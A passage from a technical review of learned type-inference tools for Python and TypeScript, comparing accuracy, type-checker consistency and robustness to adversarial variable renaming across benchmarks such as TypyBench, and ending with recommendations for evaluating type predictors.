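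The most accurate model, LambdaNet, did worst with the compiler, probably in part because it predicted the fewest uninformative types, such as `any`. The compiler accepts `any` almost everywhere, so a model that often predicts it causes few errors. But `any` does not help the programmer, and it cannot match a specific handwritten type. The accuracy figures are less certain than the others, because Yee and Guha could compare only 187 to 378 types per model with handwritten declarations.

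A single mistake can make a package fail. In the package `decamelize`, DeepTyper correctly typed both parameters of a helper function as strings, but it also typed the function itself as a string. The compiler then reported errors at the function's definition and where the package calls it.

Some failures have more to do with JavaScript than with the models. The package `array-unique` uses one variable as a number in one loop and as a string in the next. Annotating it as either type causes an error, so a programmer has to rewrite the code or settle for `any`.

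A package can also type-check with a wrong annotation. In `@gar/promisify`, a function checks that its argument is a function and raises an error if it is not. LambdaNet annotated the argument as a string. The compiler accepted this because a string would fail the function's runtime check. But if the annotation were right, the function would always raise an error.

### How errors compound

Suppose that a model predicts each type in a file correctly with probability $a$, and that its errors are independent. It gets all $n$ types right with probability

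$$P(\text{all correct}) = a^n.$$

Oh and colleagues tested on twelve Python projects, which contain 12,984 parameter and return types in 633 files, or about 20 per file. The accuracies below are for their system, SALT, with two language models.

| Accuracy per type | Chance that all 20 types are right |
|---|---|
| 85.8% (GLM-4.7) | 4.7% |
| 93.1% (GPT-5.5) | 24% |
| 96.6% | 50% |

The smallest of the twelve projects has 228 types. At 93.1% accuracy, the formula gives a chance of less than one in ten million that all of them are right.

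Independence is only an approximation because errors tend to occur together. If a model is wrong about a class, it may predict the wrong type for every parameter that receives an object of that class. Types are also easier to predict in some code than in other code. In the GPT-5.5 run, SALT's accuracy ranged from 88% on the project `typer` to 100% on `private-gpt`, though `private-gpt` had only 38 types to predict.

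When errors cluster, more files are entirely correct. Suppose a model correctly infers every type in half the files and about 86.2% of the types in the other half. Its average accuracy is still 93.1%, but it gets all 20 types right in about 53% of files instead of 24%. Files also differ in length, and shorter ones are more likely to be free of errors.

The formula counts exact matches, which is a stricter test than whether a file passes a type checker. If only three in ten wrong types caused a type checker error, about 66% of files with 20 types would pass when the model's accuracy is 93.1%.

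Testing predictions one at a time can therefore give a misleading picture of a whole program. Allamanis and colleagues inserted about 350,000 of Typilus's predictions separately, ran the type checker mypy after each, and found that 89% caused no error. If the predictions were independent, only about 10% of files with 20 of them would pass with all 20 inserted. The real figure could be higher because errors cluster. It could also be lower, because most of the surrounding code in the test had no annotations, so a wrong type had less to conflict with than it would in a fully annotated program.

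### Similar types, different numbers of conflicts

Dong and colleagues designed TypyBench to measure both the quality of individual types and how well they fit together. It contains 50 Python repositories, from which they removed the annotations and any types mentioned in the documentation inside the code.

Their similarity score, TypeSim, gives partial credit for a type that supports many of the same operations as the correct one. If $O(t)$ is the set of operations that type $t$ supports, apart from those that all types share, then for simple types

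$$s(t,t') = \frac{|O(t)\cap O(t')|}{|O(t)\cup O(t')|}.$$

TypeSim gives an integer and a floating-point number a similarity of 0.6, and an integer and a string 0.06. For a type with parts, such as `List[int]`, it averages the score of the outer type with that of its contents. Predicting `Sequence[float]` instead of `List[int]` therefore scores 0.65, the average of 0.7 for the outer types and 0.6 for the contents. For a union such as `int | str`, the score uses the best pairing of the members.

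The consistency score, TypeCheck, is the number of errors that mypy reports in five categories, such as passing an argument of the wrong type, so a lower score is better. Dong and colleagues tested language models from 2024, giving them one file at a time.

| Source of the types | TypeSim | Errors per repository | Types missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 1 | 141.8 | none |
| GPT-4o | 0.804 | 366.0 | 9.9% |
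| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.795 | 214.6 | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.788 | 127.1 | 11.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.363 | 187.5 | 50.8% |

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet differ by less than 0.02 in TypeSim similarity, but GPT-4o's types caused nearly three times as many errors. Part of the reason is that TypeSim gives partial credit to types that conflict with the correct ones. For example, predicting `List[int]` for `List[str]` scores 0.53, even though any code that treats the items as strings will cause an error.

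The error count can mislead as well. Llama 3 8B caused about half as many errors as GPT-4o, but it failed to give half of the types, and a missing type cannot conflict with anything. The average also depends heavily on a few repositories. The developers' annotations produced no errors in some projects and 1,222 in DB-GPT. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a lower average than the developers but did worse than them on 29 of the 50 repositories.

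All nine models did worse on complicated types. On average, their exact-match rate fell from 70% for simple types to 21% for types nested five levels deep. TypeSim fell only from 0.73 to 0.60, because it gives partial credit when a model gets the outer layers right but misses a detail inside. Scores on rare types were lower than the overall score in 40 of the 50 repositories.

Part of the inconsistency came from showing the models only one file at a time. When Dong and colleagues gave GPT-4o the whole code of three small repositories, the errors fell from 84 to 15, from 17 to 4, and from 6 to 0. But similarity also fell sharply in two of the three, possibly because the model had to produce so many types in one answer.

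Later work shows the gap between accuracy and consistency within a single system. In *Co-Evolution of Types and Dependencies*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested versions of their tool PyTIR on twelve large Python repositories. They selected the repositories from TypyBench and updated them to newer releases.

| Version | Exact matches | New type errors |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 72% | 4,186 |
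| With related code from elsewhere in the repository | 81% | 3,478 |
| With corrections based on mypy's errors | 81% | 659 |
| With both | 84% | 554 |
| With both, using DeepSeek-R1 | 83% | 335 |

Two versions match the developers' types equally often, but one causes more than five times as many errors. Some of that difference comes from `Any`, which PyTIR inserts when it cannot find a type that avoids a conflict. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, was slightly less accurate than DeepSeek-V3 but caused 40% fewer errors.

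The highest accuracy on TypyBench projects in these studies is SALT's 93.1% with GPT-5.5, from October 2026. PyTIR's accuracy is well below that, at 84%, but the two studies used different selections of projects, and SALT could draw on typed code in this run. The remaining 7% could be harmless differences in wording or contradictions between files, so accuracy alone does not show how many conflicts they would cause.

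### Why these tests cannot replace adversarial accuracy

Adversarial accuracy cannot exceed ordinary accuracy, either overall or on any group of positions. Typilus is 22.5% accurate on rare types, so its adversarial accuracy on them is at most 22.5%. Bielik and Vechev's experiment could not reveal this kind of weakness because it used only nine labels.

High accuracy on unmodified code does not guarantee any minimum level of robustness. A model could predict every type in a repository correctly, cause no type errors, and still predict wrong types after someone renames a variable. None of the tests in this section would reveal this, because they evaluate the model only on code as its developers wrote it.

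Improving a model's accuracy may do little for its robustness, as Bielik and Vechev found when they added training data. For example, training on a company's own code may teach a model the company's classes and naming habits without making it less dependent on names.

A tester could rename the local variables throughout a TypyBench project, run a model on the original and renamed versions, and compare the numbers of wrong types and mypy errors. This would show whether the renaming breaks only scattered predictions or makes annotations across the whole project contradict one another.

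## What the results mean for relying on learned analysers

Whether a fragile type predictor is good enough depends on how its predictions are used. A developer can reject a bad suggestion, but a tool that edits code automatically may act on it. If a security check relies on the predictions, an attacker can search for code edits that cause a wrong prediction.

### Three uses of a predicted type

When an editor suggests a type, the developer reads it and decides whether to keep it. Average performance matters most here, because nobody is searching for the most damaging edit. Rejecting a wrong suggestion usually takes a few seconds. If the developer accepts it, the wrong type can mislead later readers and cause false type errors elsewhere. Python ignores annotations at run time, so a wrong one normally doesn't change what the program does. However, libraries such as pydantic use annotations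 to validate data as the program runs, so a wrong type can make a working program reject valid input.

Bielik and Vechev argue that robustness matters even without an attacker, because the editor queries the model again each time the programmer changes the program. A suggestion that changes when someone renames an unrelated variable is hard to trust. The important measure for the developer is how often ordinary edits cause such changes. Adversarial accuracy gives only a lower bound on accuracy under any mix of the edits tried, because it counts a prediction as correct only if it is right under every one of them.

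Other users never look at the individual types. The tool paper *Typify* describes a developer who infers types for a whole project and passes them to another program, such as a static analyser. Suppose a refactoring tool uses such types to rename the field `time` in the class `MyNetwork`. If the predictor gives the variable `network` the wrong class, the tool leaves `network.time` unchanged, and the program then reads a field that no longer exists. Average performance still matters, but the standard is much higher, because the tool acts on thousands of types and one mistake can break the program. Such a tool can skip positions where the predictor is uncertain, so the reliability of the answers matters more than their number.

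In a security check, the person who writes the code may want the analyser to fail. Suppose an app store checks browser extensions for calls that pass text to `eval`, which runs text as code, and flags a call only if the model predicts that the argument is a string. An attacker who can run the same model can rename variables and add unused code until it predicts a number, then submit that version. The check's security therefore depends on the model's worst-case performance rather than its average accuracy, since a single wrong type can let malicious code through.

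Published adversarial accuracies may be too optimistic for this purpose. The networks from 2020 were tested against a limited random search, but an attacker could try more edits or use gradients. Abstention helps only if the check treats a missing answer as suspicious, since otherwise the attacker can look for edits that make the model abstain. Bielik and Vechev's most reliable network almost never gave a wrong type, but it abstained on about 70% of positions even before any edit. Sending all of these to human reviewers would be expensive.

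None of the type-prediction studies tested a deployment of this kind. The closest evidence is the malware test in Bielik's 2020 talk, where edits defeated the detector almost completely.

### How rule-based analysers compare

A type checker uses a variable's name only to find the declaration it refers to. After a consistent renaming, every use still leads to the same declaration, so the checker infers the same types. Its accuracy under adversarial renaming therefore equals its ordinary accuracy, and establishing this doesn't require a search for adversarial names.

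Other edits can still affect it. For example, Python code can load a module whose name is stored in a variable:

```
module_name = "os.path"
mod = importlib.import_module(module_name)
```

The analyser Typify cannot identify the module that these lines import, so it gives `mod` the type `Any`. Replacing an ordinary import with these lines therefore removes the type without changing the program's behaviour. An attacker could use this against a security check that ignores `Any`. For a developer, losing a type is usually less harmful than getting a wrong one.

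Some tools without a neural network also depend on names. When Typify finds no useful evidence in how the program uses a variable, it searches annotated code for lines similar to those around the variable. If that fails too, it compares the variable's name with the names of available types. Renaming can change the result of either step.

Rule-based tools are precise where their rules apply, but Lin and colleagues note that such tools cover too little code that calls external functions or uses dynamic features. *Typify* reports that Meta's Pyre Infer matched 35.2% of return types but only 9.4% of parameter types and 6.9% of variable types. A function's body often determines its return type, while its parameter types depend on its callers. In the same tests, the neural network Type4Py matched 46.0% of parameter types and 55.2% of variable types.

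Type4Py matched the correct type at 51.2% of all positions, and Pyre Infer at 10.4%. Edits would have to break about 80% of Type4Py's correct predictions to reduce it to Pyre Infer's level, and the highest break rate among the 2020 networks was 49%. Nobody has measured Type4Py's break rate, which could be higher because it chooses among many more types. Still, a fragile network may well give more correct types under attack than a conservative rule-based tool gives on ordinary code. It also gives many more wrong ones, because it predicts a type where the rule-based tool would leave a blank.

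Imprecise types can also cause a type checker to miss errors. Altmayer Pizzorno and Berger give the example of a function `add(a, b)` that returns `a + b`, which a program calls with either two numbers or two strings. QuAC, a static inference tool, annotates both parameters as `SupportsAdd`, a type for values that work with `+`. The type checker mypy then accepts `add(10, "bar")`, which crashes when it runs. If the annotation required both arguments to have the same type, mypy could reject the call.

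### When a fragile suggestion is still useful

Once a developer accepts an annotation, it stays in the source code and does not change if someone later renames the parameter, however fragile the model that suggested it. Fragility matters only when the model predicts a type, since a different name might have led it to miss the right one. If a reliable filter then removed all wrong suggestions, fragility would only reduce the number of annotations.

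A type checker can serve as a partial filter. *TypeWriter* describes a historical example from Facebook, which combines a neural network with the checker Pyre:

1. The network ranks several candidate types for each missing annotation.
2. The tool inserts the top candidate everywhere and runs the checker.
3. If the checker reports new errors, the tool changes one annotation to a lower-ranked candidate or leaves that position blank, then runs the checker again.
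4. When the search ends, the tool keeps the version with the lowest score.

With $m$ annotations missing at the start, the default score is

$$\text{score} = n_{\text{missing}} + (m+1)\, n_{\text{errors}}.$$

Leaving every position blank adds only $m$ to the score, so even one new type error is worse than any number of blanks.

The paper works through this example, slightly shortened here:

```
def find_match(color):
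    for candidate in get_colors():
        if color == candidate:
            return color
    return None

def get_colors():
    return ["red", "blue", "green"]
```

| Position | First candidate | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| `color` | `int` | `str` | `bool` |
| result of `find_match` | `str` | `Optional[str]` | `None` |
| result of `get_colors` | `List[str]` | `List[Any]` | `str` |

When the tool inserts its first candidate for each type, the checker reports an error in the return type of `find_match`, which is annotated as returning a string but can return `None`. The tool switches to `Optional[str]`, which allows a string or `None`. The checker still reports an error because the function returns `color`, which is annotated as an integer. The tool then tries `str` for `color`, the errors disappear, and it keeps all three types.

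The checker's result does not depend on the parameter's name. If a renaming moved `bool` to the top of the list for `color`, the checker would reject it for the same reason it rejects `int`, and the search could still reach `str`. Checking can therefore correct some errors caused by renaming, as long as the right type remains among the candidates.

### What the checker cannot catch

Suppose that a similar function uses a module called `legacy`, which has no annotations:

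```
from legacy import load, store

def save_color(color) -> None:
    store(color)

save_color(load("theme"))
```

Here `load` returns a string, so the right type for `color` is `str`. But the checker gives both the result of `load` and the parameter of `store` the type `Any`, which is compatible with everything. If the network's first candidate is `int`, the checker reports no error and the search stops, as it would for `str` or `bool`. The final annotation is the network's first choice, so a renaming that changes this choice also changes the annotation.

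A type checker can miss a mistake in a function that lacks an annotation. Pyre checks a function's body only if its return type is annotated, so TypeWriter fills in return types before it tries parameter types.

The tool's developers removed all 346 annotations from 50 Facebook files, then tested the search on those files. The table gives the results for the faster of two search strategies.

| Candidates per position | Types kept | Kept types that match the developers' | Share that match |
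|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 176 | 155 | 88% |
| 3 | 213 | 169 | 79% |
| 5 | 248 | 188 | 76% |

The network's first choice was correct at 192 positions and wrong or missing at the other 154. After the search with one candidate, 155 correct types and 21 that did not match remained. The checker therefore removed most of the wrong types, but also 37 correct ones. *Do Machine Learning Models Produce TypeScript Types That Type Check?* points out that a type error appears where the program uses a value, which may be far from the faulty annotation. This likely explains some of the loss, because a search can clear the error by deleting either the wrong annotation or a correct one that conflicts with it.

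Raising the number of candidates from one to five added 72 types, but only 33 more matches with the developers' annotations. Trying candidates until one passes the type checker favours types that the checker cannot reject, and these are not always right. Some of the mismatches are harmless, such as `List` where the developer had written `List[str]`.

These files suited the method because they had passed the checker with their original annotations. In Facebook's code as a whole, 68% of functions had a return type and half of all arguments were annotated. In a project with few annotations, the checker would have much less to compare a prediction with.

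Checking also took time. A file with seven missing types and five candidates for each has $6^7$, or about 280,000, possible combinations, because each type can also be left blank. The search stopped after trying seven combinations per missing type, or 49 for this file. Each run of the checker typically took several seconds, so the search could last minutes. That is acceptable for an overnight job, but *Neural Software Analysis* (2020) notes that code completion leaves no time for slow validation at every prediction.

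### Using other evidence first

Altmayer Pizzorno and Berger object that validation can only discard wrong predictions, which may leave more of the code without types. Another approach is to get as many types as possible from more dependable evidence and use a network for the rest.

The technical paper *Typify* combines the static analyser with Type4Py in this way. Typify gives high confidence to types that it traces through assignments and function calls, medium confidence to those it takes from similar annotated code, and low confidence to guesses from names. In the combined system, Type4Py supplies the answer wherever Typify's confidence is low. These are the shares of types that matched exactly on a large Python test set:

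| Position | Typify alone | Type4Py alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variables | 62.7% | 55.2% | 75.0% |
| Parameters | 43.0% | 46.0% | 60.0% |
| Return values | 38.4% | 33.9% | 48.0% |

Combining Typify with Type4Py beats the better of the two by about 10 to 14 percentage points, so Type4Py is often right where Typify has little evidence. Renaming should not affect Typify's high-confidence types, because Typify traces them without using the meaning of names. The types that come from Type4Py, or that Typify takes from similar code, remain vulnerable to renaming. Typify records a confidence level for each type, so an automatic tool could act only on the high-confidence ones and leave the rest for a developer to review.

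The editor extension also lists the function calls behind an inferred type, so a developer can check the evidence. In the tool paper's study of five computer science students, all agreed that the extension helped them understand a project faster. They had all done similar tasks without it first, so practice may explain part of the benefit.

RightTyper, by Altmayer Pizzorno and Berger, runs the program and records the types of the values that each function receives and returns, for the first five calls and then during short, randomly timed periods. This slows the program by about 27%. On five widely used Python packages, its annotations were on average 77.2% similar to the developers' own, compared with 72.6% for GPT-4o and 19.8% for the rule-based tool pytype. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the comparison is a poor guide to how current language models would do.

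Renaming a variable does not change the values a program passes around, so RightTyper should give essentially the same types afterwards. But it can infer types only from code that runs. If a test suite never calls a function, that function gets no types, and if a test passes an unintended value, the annotation may include that value's type. An attacker could also write a program that uses harmless values during the test run and different ones later.

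There are no published results on edited programs for RightTyper or for Typify, with or without Type4Py. Their resistance to renaming follows from how they work, but nobody has measured how much of it remains once heuristics and a neural network fill in the missing types. The evaluation of TypeWriter did not cover edited programs either.

### Learning rules instead of a network

Bielik, Raychev and Vechev (2016), in *Learning a Static Analyzer from Data*, used harmful edits to learn an analyser whose rules a person can read. They did not predict types, although they suggest type analysis as a future use. One of their two tasks was to work out which object a JavaScript variable may refer to, as in this program:

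```
var b = {};
a = b;
```

The right rule is that `a` refers to whatever `b` refers to. A bad rule might use the object created in the statement just before the assignment. Both rules give the right answer for this program. To tell them apart, the system can insert `var c = 1;` between the two lines. The bad rule now gives `a` the value 1, so the edited program is a counterexample. The system adds it to the training examples and learns again, repeating this until it finds no more counterexamples.

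Bielik and colleagues applied the method to `this`, a JavaScript keyword whose meaning depends on how the program calls a function. In `list.filter(test, owner)`, for example, `this` refers to `owner` inside the function `test`, but without the second argument it can refer to the global object. For `filter`, they started with 408 examples from JavaScript's official test suite, and the search added 76 counterexamples. The final analysis has 38 instructions and six branches.

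The rules from the first round of learning sometimes relied on variable names or the fixed position of a parameter, much like the shortcuts that neural networks learn. Counterexamples made by editing programs eliminated those rules. Some edits renamed variables or added unused code, while others changed the program's behaviour, for example with new constants. Running the edited program gave the new correct answer.

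Bielik and colleagues also trained an analyser on a dataset about 100 times larger, made by applying every available edit to every program. This analyser gave exact answers in only 70.1% of cases on the smaller dataset, which included the counterexamples. The analyser trained on the smaller dataset was exact in about 99.9% of cases on the larger one. The smaller dataset is the harder test because its counterexamples are difficult by design, but the results suggest that well-chosen edits can be more useful for training than a much larger number of indiscriminate ones.

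Adversarial training helped the 2020 networks much less than it helped the learned rules, probably because a rule uses only a few parts of a program and can ignore names entirely, while most of those networks process the whole file. When no exact rule fits all the examples, the learner falls back on a broader answer that includes the correct one. The analyser is therefore sound on every training example, though not necessarily on other programs. An expert can also read and correct the rules.

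The method requires someone to design a language for writing the rules. It would also help little with the parameter of `greet`, because the parameter's name is the main evidence that it is a string. Renaming the parameter would produce a counterexample to any rule that used the name, and the learner would have to fall back on a type that admits every value.

### What an evaluation should report

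The evidence supports a recommendation, although none of these studies follows it in full. An evaluation of a type predictor should report four results together, because any one of them can look good while another is poor:

- accuracy on unedited code, with separate figures for rare types and for parameters
- adversarial accuracy, along with the kinds of edit, the number of tries and the search method
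- coverage, both before and after the edits
- the share of files and whole projects that pass a type checker with the predicted types inserted, and how many of those types are `any`

The test should cover the whole system that people will use. If a product filters its predictions with a type checker, the tester should edit the program first, then run both the model and the filter and score the final annotations. This would show how many broken predictions the checker repairs or removes. The tester should separately count wrong types that pass the checker, because the user gets no warning about them.

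Evaluations should report separate results for positions where the code determines the type, because a changed answer is clearly a defect in the model only at those positions. For a model used in an editor, they should also report the share of correct predictions that a single ordinary renaming breaks. For a security check, the search for adversarial changes should be as strong as one an attacker could run, and an abstention should count as a failure unless the check blocks the code or sends it to a reviewer.
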